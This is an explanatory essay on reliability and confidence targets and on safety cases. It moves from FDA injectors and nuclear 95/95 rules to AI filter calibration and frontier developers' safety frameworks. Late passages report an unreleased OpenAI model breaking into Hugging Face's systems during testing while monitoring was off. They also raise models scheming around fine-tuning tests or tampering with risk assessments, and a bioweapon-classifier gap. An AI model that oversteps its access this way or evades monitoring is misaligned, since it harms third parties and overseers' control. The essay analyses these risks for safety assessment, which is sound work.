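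The FDA chose the limit of 1 failure in 100,000 by ruling out the figures on either side. In its experience, a failure rate around 1 in 10,000 was likely to lead to unacceptable harm and recalls. Requiring a rate below 1 in a million could delay products or cause shortages, which would also leave patients without the drug. Recent applications had shown that manufacturers could meet the 1 in 100,000 limit. The agency gives no comparable argument for the 95% confidence level.

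A zero-failure test of this claim would use up 299,572 injectors. The FDA instead suggests a fault tree, a diagram that breaks "failed to inject" down into causes such as a blocked needle or a trigger that is too stiff. The manufacturer then measures the relevant parts. Suppose it measures the trigger force on 60 injectors, and the forces follow a bell curve. It can be 95% confident that 99.999% of triggers are light enough if the average force plus about 5.1 standard deviations is below the maximum allowed. Sixty measurements are enough, where a pass-fail test would need nearly 300,000 trials, because each measurement shows how close a trigger came to failing.

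This saving depends on the bell curve, and testing sixty triggers can't show whether the curve holds five standard deviations from the average. If stiff triggers are more common than the curve implies, the true confidence is lower than 95%. The FDA asks for evidence to support the method and for a check on whether the causes in the fault tree are independent.

The target is stricter than a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, because an injector that failed at exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing the zero-failure test. A manufacturer that expects to pass has to aim for a much lower rate. The FDA nevertheless describes the target as equivalent to finding 1 failure per 100,000 injections after launch, and Kindeva Drug Delivery (2025), a maker of injectors, presents the two as alternatives. Companies have kept using the target even though the guidance isn't binding, and the FDA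 still listed the guidance as a draft, "not for implementation", in March 2026.

### The nuclear 95/95 rule

Nuclear regulators apply confidence levels to computer simulations. The usual rule is that there should be a 95% probability, at 95% confidence, that the hottest fuel rod avoids a change in boiling that would make it overheat. The NRC quotes this rule, which engineers call a 95/95 criterion, in its *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, a review of a method from the reactor company NuScale. Kloos and Pointner (2016), in *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion*, describe a similar criterion for accidents in which a reactor loses its coolant. The fuel's metal casing must stay below 1,200 °C with at least 95% probability, at a stated confidence level.

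Engineers don't know the exact power level, pump performance or material properties at the moment of an accident, so they draw these values at random and run the simulation many times. The first of the two 95% figures is the share of all possible runs that must stay below the temperature limit. The second is how confident the engineers must be that this share is met, since the runs they did might have been unusually cool by chance. Neither is the chance of a meltdown, because the calculation assumes that the accident has already begun.

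Mendizábal Sanz (2024), in *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis*, a book from Spain's nuclear regulator, explains why 59 runs are enough. The method came out of factory inspection. Walter Shewhart, a founder of statistical quality control, wanted limits that would contain a stated share of a factory's output with stated confidence, and the mathematician Samuel Wilks found a general solution in 1941. If the engineers do 59 runs, the chance that every one of them falls in the coolest 95% of possible results is

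$$0.95^{59}\approx 0.0485$$

So with slightly more than 95% confidence, the hottest of the 59 runs is at least as hot as the true 95th percentile. If that run stays below 1,200 °C, the design passes. This is the zero-failure formula with *p* = 0.05. As with the filter, engineers can allow failures if they do more runs. They need 93 runs to use the second-hottest result and 124 to use the third-hottest.

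The method works for any continuous distribution of temperatures, which helps to explain its popularity, but it can be wasteful. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tried it on a bell curve whose 95th percentile was 1.645, and the 59-run estimate was 2.313, about 41% too high. A reactor design that stays below the limit in 99% of possible runs would pass the 59-run test only 55% of the time. With 124 runs and two allowed above the limit, it would pass 87% of the time. Extra runs take computing time but don't destroy anything, so a nuclear engineer can use them to reduce the producer's risk in a way that an injector maker can't.

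Mendizábal Sanz also considers the alternative of combining the two kinds of uncertainty. If *Y* is the peak temperature and *L* the limit, the separate version requires

$$P_{\text{sample}}\{P(Y<L)\ge 0.95\}\ge 0.95$$

and the combined version requires only that the average of *P*(*Y* < *L*), taken over the samples the engineers might have drawn, be at least 0.95. The highest of *n* runs exceeds a new run with an average probability of *n*/(*n* + 1), so 19 runs would satisfy the combined version. Mendizábal Sanz prefers to keep them separate, mainly because that is stricter in all but very unusual cases. The difference disappears as the number of runs grows.

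### An eye-screening AI

The 2018 pivotal trial of IDx-DR, an AI system that looks for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, shows how easily a reader can confuse a reliability target with a confidence target. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten US primary-care sites. The system's sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it flagged, was 87.2%, against a benchmark of 85% set in advance. Its specificity, the share of healthy patients it cleared, was 90.7%, against a benchmark of 82.5%.

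Both estimates beat their benchmarks, and the 95% confidence interval for specificity started at 88.3%, comfortably above its benchmark. But the interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial didn't show with 95% confidence that the system catches at least 85% of cases. This is partly because only about 200 of the 819 patients in the main analysis had the disease, and healthy patients provide no evidence about sensitivity. Meeting a rule that required 95% confidence in at least 85% sensitivity would have taken a larger trial or a better system.

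### Average and high-probability guarantees in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have built both kinds of target into methods for tuning a model. In many tasks, a developer can reduce errors by making the model more cautious. A diagnostic model can list five possible diseases instead of two, and a filter can block requests that look only slightly suspicious. The developer tries different settings on calibration data, which the model hasn't trained on, and looks for the least cautious setting that keeps errors below a limit.

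Stephen Bates, Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced risk-controlling prediction sets in 2021. For each setting *λ*, their method computes an upper confidence bound on the error rate *R*(*λ*). It then chooses the least cautious setting for which that bound, and the bound for every more cautious setting, is below the limit *α*. If *δ* is the permitted chance of being wrong, the chosen setting satisfies

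$$P\{R(\hat\lambda)\le\alpha\}\ge 1-\delta$$

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues followed this in 2022 with conformal risk control, which has a weaker guarantee. It chooses the least cautious setting for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R_n(\lambda)+\frac{B}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

where *R̂*<sub>*n*</sub> is the error rate on *n* calibration examples and *B* is the largest possible loss on one example. This ensures that the expected loss on the next example is at most *α*. The average covers the random choice of calibration data as well as the next example. Both methods assume that new cases come from the same source as the calibration data, and conformal risk control also needs errors to fall, or at least not rise, as the model becomes more cautious.

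The filter has a limit of 1 in 1,000 and 5,000 harmful requests for calibration. Each miss counts as a loss of 1, so a setting with *k* misses meets the requirement of conformal risk control if (*k* + 1)/5,001 is at most 0.001, which allows up to 4 misses. Risk-controlling prediction sets at 95% confidence, using the Clopper–Pearson bound, allow at most 1. The two methods therefore disagree at 2 to 4 misses, the same range in which the first section's reliability and confidence targets disagreed.

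Suppose many companies tune their filters in this way, and each uses the most permissive setting that its method accepts. With conformal risk control, the filters' true miss rates would average almost exactly 1 in 1,000, but about 44% of the companies would exceed the limit. With risk-controlling prediction sets, only about 4% would exceed it, but these filters would usually be more cautious than necessary and so would block more harmless requests.

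An average guarantee is reasonable for someone who recalibrates often, such as a hospital that retunes its scanner software every week, because good and bad weeks offset each other. A company that calibrates a filter once and uses it for a year depends on that single calibration. If the calibration data happened to be too easy, the result affects its customers all year, even if the average across companies is good. This is the best argument for a confidence target on a system that a developer releases once at large scale.

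### The objection that 95% is a convention

The 95% figure has no deep justification. In 1989, the NRC accepted a 95% probability level for simulations of coolant accidents, and said it had chosen the figure mainly for consistency with standard engineering practice. Its guidance at the time didn't require a confidence level. According to Mendizábal Sanz, regulators began to ask for explicit probability and confidence levels after the German company GRS popularized Wilks' method. The 95% confidence level seems to have spread partly because Wilks' method was a convenient way to calculate it.

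Other fields use different confidence levels. The fingerprint rule uses 80%, and IEC 61508 uses 70% for hardware data and offers 95% or 99% for old software. For a limit of 1 in 1,000 with no failures allowed, 70% confidence takes 1,204 tests, 80% takes 1,609 and 99% takes 4,603. If nobody can justify 95%, a developer may fairly ask why it should pay for the 2,995 tests that level requires.

The usual reply is that every rule for passing a test has a consumer's risk, whether or not anyone has written it down. Suppose a rule requires only a point estimate below 1 in 1,000. A filter whose miss rate is exactly at that limit would pass a test of 100 requests 90% of the time and, as in the first section, a test of 5,000 requests 44% of the time. Using the average with a uniform prior is better, because passing then takes 999 requests without a miss. But a filter at the limit would still pass that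 test 37% of the time, so the rule in effect requires 63% confidence. A rule that doesn't set a confidence level still implies one, and the implied level changes with the length of the test.

This reply is sound, but it only shows that a rule should name a level, not that the level should be 95% rather than 80%. A regulator could work out a level from the harm that each kind of mistake would do, instead of following convention. Requiring the customary figure does have the practical merit that a company can't pick 80% after learning that its product fails at 95%. The limits themselves are often conventions too. Aviation's limit of one in a billion rests on the assumption that an aircraft has 100 ways to fail, and few people see that as a reason to drop the limit.

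Supporters also answer the complaint that confidence levels don't add up across a machine's parts. Epstein and Liao (2005), in *Treatment of Confidence levels When Allocating System Reliability Requirements*, agree that misallocating confidence levels to parts can produce unrealistic requirements and long, costly development. They advise engineers to set test objectives from what the whole system has to achieve, rather than give each part its own reliability and confidence target. A contract with a supplier can still specify a failure rate without a confidence level. The confidence requirement applies to the finished product or, for an AI company, to the chatbot with its filter in place.

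A regulator can't work out from the consumer's risk alone how many of the products that pass are bad, because that also depends on what companies submit. Suppose they submit 1,000 filters, of which 900 miss exactly 1 in 1,000 and should fail, and 100 miss 3 in 10,000 and should pass. In the 2,995-request test, about 45 of the bad filters and about 41 of the good ones pass, so more than half of the certified filters should have failed, even though the test works as designed. The longer test, which allows five misses, would pass 45 bad filters and 90 good ones.

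## The case for judging confidence in the whole safety argument

The confidence levels used for fuses, injectors and reactor simulations account only for the chance that an unlucky sample misled the tester. A company that sends its filter 5,000 harmful requests can calculate that chance, but not whether those were the right requests to test or whether the filter will be switched on when real ones arrive. Engineers who write safety cases think doubts like these are often larger than the statistical doubt, so they want whoever approves a release to judge the whole argument for it, including the premises.

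### A filter that wasn't running

Anthropic uses classifiers, AI systems that read conversations with its models and block any that might help someone make a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company disclosed in August 2026 that these classifiers had not run on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. A software flag meant only for internal use had turned the blocking off. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these people, but Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

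Measuring the classifiers' miss rate, however precisely, would not have revealed this. Suppose a filter misses 4 in 10,000 of the harmful requests it checks, but 1 in 100 harmful requests never reach it. The overall miss rate is then slightly more than 1 in 100, ten times the limit in the earlier example. Testing the filter on a million requests would not reduce that rate.

Anthropic's safety claims assumed that the classifiers covered the people who could reach the models, and the gap made that assumption false. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February while the gap was still open, had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. The company has since raised its rating of the risk at that time.

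To find out whether anyone had taken advantage of the gap, Anthropic used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to search every message people sent in the period. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tested the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the exercises chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. That conclusion also depends on an assumption, that the search flagged the conversations that mattered.

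The company also wrote that the discovery suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi (2026) agrees that this is the main worry. If someone told him they had got past the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had literally gone around them.

### Assumption doubt

Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, worked out how doubt about premises affects a statistical result. In their example, the software of a protection system handles 4,603 test demands without a failure, which gives 99% confidence that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000. This assumes that the test demands resemble real ones and are independent of each other. If *α* is the doubt that remains after the test, here 1%, and *p* is the chance that the assumptions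 are false, then

$$P(\text{claim is false, given the test result})\le\alpha(1-p)+p$$

The second term, the assumption doubt, reflects the worst case, in which the claim is false whenever the assumptions are false. An assessor who is 99% sure of the assumptions has a total doubt of 1.99%, about twice the doubt from the test alone.

More testing reduces *α* but does not change *p*. Under this bound, someone who is 95% sure that the test requests resemble real attacks cannot be more than 95% sure of the claim, however many requests they send. To be 95% sure overall after a test at the 99% level, they would need to be about 96% sure of the assumptions. The bound is pessimistic, since a filter tested on the wrong requests may still be a good filter. But a company can use it to decide when to stop adding test requests and start checking where they came from.

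British engineers have proposed a general duty to do this kind of checking. Much UK safety regulation requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means that an owner keeps reducing a risk until the next improvement would cost far more than it is worth. A 1998 study of computers in safety-critical uses recommended a companion principle, that developers should be "as confident as reasonably practicable" (ACARP) that their safety claims are true. The recommendation had not been adopted by 2007. Bloomfield and colleagues, two of whom belonged to the group behind the study, point out that engineers often do analysis and testing that raises confidence in software without changing it. They see this work as part of reducing risk, because ruling out the worst possibilities usually lowers the expected failure probability.

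Checking that every route to a model passes through the classifiers would surely count as reasonably practicable for a large AI company. But ACARP doesn't set a minimum level of confidence. If nobody can get good evidence about how attackers will behave, a developer could be as confident as reasonably practicable and still not be very confident.

### A second line of argument

An engineer can reduce assumption doubt with a multi-legged argument, which supports the same claim on two different grounds. At Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, one leg of the argument for the protection software was based on the quality of its development process, and the other on direct evaluation of the finished program.

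Bloomfield and Littlewood give an example in which each leg provides 90% confidence if its assumptions hold, and each set of assumptions has a 10% chance of being false. One leg by itself then gives 81% confidence. The benefit of a second leg depends on *r*, the chance that both sets of assumptions are false together. If the assessor gives no extra credit when both legs hold, the doubt is at most *α*(1 − *r*) + *r*:

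| Chance that both sets of assumptions are false | Confidence from two legs |
|---|---|
| 1%, as with independent assumptions | 89.1% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 10%, because they always fail together | 81% |

This calculation allows at most 90% confidence, so independent legs remove nearly all the doubt about assumptions. That benefit disappears if the legs always fail together. Combining a test with a mathematical proof can give higher confidence. Suppose the proof shows that a program matches its specification, but there is a 10% chance that the specification is wrong. If the two legs' assumptions are independent, the combined confidence is 98.1%.

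Even these legs can affect each other. A single failure in testing refutes a proof that the software has no faults, leaving the developer with only the testing leg. That leg may still be enough, because one failure in about 6,600 demands supports a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence. Bloomfield and Littlewood also doubt that assumptions are usually independent. Engineers who discover that their tests were unrepresentative have learned that they don't understand the system well, so they should also be less sure of the specification. Even physicists, who constantly check each other's work, were overconfident for more than a century about how accurately they had measured constants such as the speed of light.

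Anthropic's gap shows how one cause can disable two safeguards. A company might argue that its models are safe because classifiers block harmful requests and reviewers would notice an attacker in the flagged traffic. On the contractor platforms, the same setting turned off both blocking and logging, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer. An assessor who had treated blocking and review as independent would have been far too confident that the models were safe.

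### When the calculated risk is tiny

Assumption doubt matters most when a calculation gives a very low risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. This is only the probability if the report's argument is sound. If the report's figure is *c*, the chance that its argument is flawed is *f*, and the chance of the catastrophe given a flaw is *d*, the full probability is

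$$P(\text{catastrophe})=c\,(1-f)+d\,f$$

If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if it is, the full probability of the catastrophe is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

The chance of a flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that medical journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and a paper can have serious flaws without being retracted. An argument can go wrong in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons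 and got 15 because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 after one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

Their main example is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One analysis for a collider at Brookhaven, in the US, put the risk from an exotic form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis needed about 30 steps, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument had about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the risk it calculated. The safety case for the collider did contain a flaw, because it counted the survival of planets and stars as evidence of safety even though nobody could observe a universe in which their own planet had been destroyed. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick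 Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion, so the collider was apparently safe despite the flaw.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same criticism of the safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano defended the collider's safety by speaking of probabilities below 10<sup>-40</sup>, but nobody can be that sure of an argument in physics.

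The hardest quantity to estimate is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. If that is also one in a billion, finding a flaw would not change the estimated risk. Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what value to use, but think that anyone who relies on a low one should have to argue for it. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running the Large Hadron Collider, and its safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The probability of catastrophe given a flaw would still have to be below 0.15%.

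They also answer the objection that extra uncertainty could just as well mean the risk is lower. An estimate of one in a billion can rise much further than it can fall. Their own argument may also be flawed, but even a 10% chance that it is right raises the one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in 10 million.

A limit of 1 in 1,000 is far less extreme, but shaky premises can still matter. Take the filter with 2 misses in 5,000 and an expected failure probability of 0.0006. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that attackers will use methods missing from the test, and that the filter would then miss 1 request in 10. The expected failure probability becomes

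$$0.99\times0.0006+0.01\times0.1\approx0.0016$$

The filter now fails the reliability target. The doubt about attackers alone contributes 0.001, which is the entire limit, so more testing on the same kind of requests could not make the filter pass.

### A safety case in seven parts

A decision to release an AI model depends on many premises, and a safety case sets them out so that people can examine each one. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to measure confidence in such a case using Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby.

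The developer first builds an argument in which evidence supports small claims, and the small claims together logically imply larger ones. If a step depends on an unstated assumption, the developer writes that assumption down as a side-claim. People then search for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim, the evidence for it, or the inference between them. The developer must either answer each defeater or change the argument or the system. Finally, someone assesses the doubts that remain and decides whether the risk is acceptable.

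Developers want their case to succeed, so Barrett and colleagues recommend that outsiders join the search and challenge the case as a prosecutor challenges a defence lawyer. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. AI companies have begun to invite such reviews. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February section on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion.

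The safety case that Barrett and colleagues studied claims that releasing an AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", because the system lacks the ability to give attackers much help. Nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of. The case therefore has a fallback, that if a new kind of attack appears, the developer will detect it and take the model offline within seven days. Barrett and colleagues divided this claim into seven parts and gave them invented probabilities:

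| Step | Time allowed | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects the new attack | 1 day | 60% | 80% |
| The developer updates the safety case | 5 days | 90% | 90% |
| The developer takes the model offline | 1 day | 80% | 70% |

The seventh part, at 80%, is the assumption that the steps follow each other without delay. If the parts are independent, the confidence in the whole claim is the product of the seven figures, about 17%. A more cautious method adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100%, but here the doubts add up to 150%, so the method doesn't guarantee any confidence in the claim.

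Barrett and colleagues then calculated how much confidence each part would need for 95% confidence in the seven-day claim. If every part has the same confidence *q*, multiplying them gives *q*<sup>7</sup> = 0.95, so *q* is about 99.27%. Adding the doubts instead gives 99.29%. A full safety case is much larger than this fragment. If it had 70 such parts, each would need about 99.93%.

This shows how quickly small doubts accumulate, but 99.3% is at the demanding end of the possible range. The same team and budget might support all three steps, for example, so the parts could tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case where all seven stood or fell together, 95% confidence in each would be enough. Dependence weakens two legs that support the same claim because both may fail at once. When every part has to hold, it helps, because the failures overlap. (Barrett and colleagues list independence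 among the assumptions of the adding method, but that method gives a valid lower limit whether or not the parts are independent.)

The fallback also has a problem that better arithmetic can't solve. If doubts remain about the monitoring, Assurance 2.0 requires someone to assess the risk from attacks the monitoring might miss. But nobody has foreseen these attacks, which is why the case relied on monitoring in the first place.

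### Fifty copies of one expert

Barrett and colleagues lacked the time and access to consult human experts, so they got their probabilities from a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model. They adapted the Delphi method, in which human experts revise their estimates after seeing their colleagues' answers. They assigned each copy a role, such as economist or futurist. Each copy gave a probability, received a summary of the panel's answers and then gave another, for up to five rounds. The process stopped early if the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points.

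They first tried the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the website's users, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. This is encouraging, but calibration is only a partial test of forecasting skill, since someone who gives every question the average rate at which the events happen can also be well calibrated.

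The panel then estimated how likely each of eight objections to the cyber safety case was to hold up. It gave seven of them between 62% and 73%, including 71% for the objection that cyber risks may outpace monitoring and 67% for the objection that developers have reasons not to shut a model down. It gave only 19% to the objection that models might scheme to get around the fine-tuning used to test them. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to fix or reduce most of these problems before relying on such a case.

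Over ten runs, the estimates varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points, which Barrett and colleagues regard as a benefit of the method. A regulator could repeat the procedure and get similar numbers. But 50 copies of one model share its mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. These answers are also much harder to score than the Metaculus forecasts, because a statement such as "developers have reasons not to shut a model down" has no date on which it comes true or false.

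### Strong claims and weaker ones

If high confidence is hard to reach, a developer can make a weaker claim. Barrett and colleagues compare this with making a strong claim, such as that the system poses no cyber risk, and accepting lower confidence in the argument for it. The weaker claim might be that the probability of cyber misuse causing more than a stated amount of damage is below a stated percentage, which the developer would then try to support with higher confidence.

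The assessor has the same choice with the filter's test results. After 2 misses in 5,000, the assessor who was 87.5% sure of a miss rate below 0.001 could instead report being 95% sure that it is below 0.00126, or 99% sure that it is below 0.0017. The same evidence supports all three statements, so a decision-maker needs a safety case to give both the claim and the confidence in it.

Barrett and colleagues see promise in the weaker claim. Bloomfield and Rushby also prefer to put the probability inside the claim when the aim is to establish how likely harm is. The developer then has to build an argument, or change the system, to meet a definite figure. But a weaker claim helps only if it remains true when the doubtful assumption fails. If there is a 5% chance that the filter's test was badly unrepresentative, loosening the limit from 0.001 to 0.0017 can't raise the guaranteed confidence above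 about 94%. A claim about total damage might do better if other safeguards limit the harm even when the filter fails.

### Criticism of the numbers

Graydon and Holloway published the best-known criticism of such calculations in 2017. According to Barrett and colleagues, they examined proposed methods for quantifying confidence in safety arguments and found that some could give implausible results. Proponents had mostly illustrated the methods with examples rather than testing them through controlled experiments or historical studies. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods "require further validation" before anyone should recommend them as part of the basis for deciding whether to deploy a critical system.

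Bloomfield and Rushby reply that this criticism shouldn't apply to Assurance 2.0, because assessors calculate probabilities only for arguments they have already judged sound, and the calculations are conservative. Barrett and colleagues think that reply still needs confirming. Checking the logic first removes one source of meaningless results, but it doesn't show that the percentages are accurate, and conservative calculations can still rank two arguments wrongly. Every extra uncertain claim lowers the total, so a developer who states more assumptions gets a worse score than one who leaves them hidden. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to raise the figure for a more thorough argument, which brings back the subjective judgement that the calculation was supposed to constrain.

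Practitioners are sceptical of quantitative methods too. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases, of whom 13 viewed them negatively and only one positively. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce qualitative evidence to a single number. The supporter had used Bayesian networks, which can represent dependence between claims, and had found experts' estimates useful.

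Bloomfield and Rushby say the absolute percentages have little significance. They recommend the calculations mainly for less critical systems and for comparing versions of an argument. In the seven-part example, answering the objection that new attacks can go unnoticed for weeks would raise the total from 17% to 25%, while answering the objection that managers might ignore the shutdown procedure would raise it only to 20%. A developer could reasonably use this comparison to decide to work on monitoring first, even without believing any of the three totals.

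Barrett and colleagues agree with this advice, which means that a regulator shouldn't compare the total with a 95% pass mark. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that the evaluator write a statement explaining why they accept the claim, which doubts they explored and what evidence would prove them wrong. Barrett and colleagues think the most realistic goal may be for developers and regulators to share a detailed understanding of the risks and of how rigorously the developer has tried to reduce them.

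## The case for thresholds written in words

Most AI developers have set no maximum probability for the catastrophes they worry about, and no level of confidence they must reach before releasing a model. Instead, they describe in words what a dangerous model could do and how good its safeguards must be, and they name the people who decide. Even Bloomfield and Rushby attach little significance to the percentages their method produces, so a developer can argue that leaving such figures out is more honest.

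### Why leave the numbers out

Engineers know how often valves stick because valves have stuck many times. Nobody has a similar count of pandemics or nationwide blackouts that someone caused with the help of an AI model. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. If AI models have caused no such catastrophe in the four years since, the formula for failure-free testing rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about one every 16 months. Showing that the rate is below one in 100 years would take 300 years without a catastrophe. The models would also have to stay the same throughout, but companies replace them every few months.

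The way OpenAI chooses which risks to track more or less guarantees that they have no record of past cases. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI gives an ability the closest attention if it could lead to harm that meets five criteria. The harm must be plausible, and severe enough to kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Tests must be able to measure the ability behind it. The harm must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The novelty requirement excludes harms with a track record, and the last requirement leaves little chance to learn from a first failure.

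This doesn't settle the matter, because nuclear engineers also had very few meltdowns to count, yet they estimated the frequency of core damage from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. OpenAI doubts that AI developers can yet be so rigorous. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard because of the complexity that emerges at each new level of AI capability. Unlike a pump in a new reactor, which behaves much like a pump in an old one, a new model may do things that no earlier model could.

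The dangers also change faster than a regulator could recalculate a limit. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, and its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in May. A limit such as "less than 1 in 10,000", set under March's definitions, would have applied to different events by the summer.

Anthropic tried a numerical rule and gave it up. Its first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer between current models and a dangerous one, measured in effective compute, which combines raw computing power with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. A year later, Anthropic reported that it hadn't designed its tests in one field to establish this buffer, that its techniques couldn't predict a buffer with confidence, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Nobody could say whether the company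 was keeping to the sixfold figure, even though it looked like a safety margin. This is probably the best example of how a number can mislead people about what a developer knows.

At about the same time, Anthropic dropped its list of tests chosen in advance, because such tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted. It has since stopped listing the exact safeguards that future models will need, a practice it found "overly rigid".

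But careful judgement can mislead people too. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring wasn't running on that model. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. The people who were supposed to know the model best had misjudged it, without any false figure to mislead them.

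The case for writing thresholds in words is also much stronger for the probability of a catastrophe than for the performance of a safeguard. Anthropic promises that the classifiers guarding against biological weapons will be at least as robust as the first ones it deployed. The promise is in words, but someone could test it by running the old and new classifiers on the same harmful requests and counting the misses. A company could therefore state how many misses it will accept in 5,000 harmful requests, even if it can't estimate the chance of a pandemic.

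### What the companies promise

Three developers' frameworks show how thresholds can be written in words. The latest version of Anthropic's policy, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels."

| Developer | What must be true | How sure the developer must be | Who decides |
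|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Attackers don't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model | Able to make a "strong argument" | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | No numerical level | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | Safeguards reduce severe risks to an acceptable level | Able to make an adequate safety case | A corporate governance body |

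The "strong argument" in Anthropic's entry belongs to a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. It reasons that the public faces the combined risk from all developers, and that if careful developers stop while careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace of development. Anthropic makes more modest promises that hold regardless of what its competitors do. It will keep or improve its existing protections, log and analyse its own AI development, and publish a risk report every three to six months. It expects to meet the industry standard for known types of biological and chemical weapons but doesn't guarantee this, because attackers keep adapting.

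Anthropic does bind itself to the "strong argument" in one situation. If it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. (If every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can already make strong arguments for safety, Anthropic promises to match their safeguards.) This is a real commitment, but somebody has to judge whether the evidence about competitors is clear enough and what counts as "soon".

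The first version of the policy was firmer. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi considers flexibility the new version's basic design principle and says the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

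Anthropic's standard of evidence rises with the danger. While sabotage by a model is merely plausible, a simple argument that the model's abilities are limited may be enough. Once models can automate research, Anthropic wants "very high evidentiary standards", because AI systems may by then do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and may be able to tamper with it. This is another case of assumption doubt, since the model under test could have corrupted the data.

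At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision in most cases. But if their case for going ahead depends heavily on other companies' models posing similar risks, they need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors.

OpenAI has two levels of capability threshold. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk from existing ways of causing severe harm, and it then needs safeguards before release. It reaches "Critical" if it could create an unprecedented way of causing such harm, and it then needs safeguards even during development. In April 2025 the company had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, and it promised to halt further development of any such model until it had. The Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership can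 accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

OpenAI says more about uncertainty in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements. It treats a one-time test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it. It adds "appropriate safety margins" before accepting a risk, and bases its conclusion on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. It also records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would stop holding, which is valuable because it gives people a list of assumptions to watch after release. But OpenAI still chooses the size of the margin each time.

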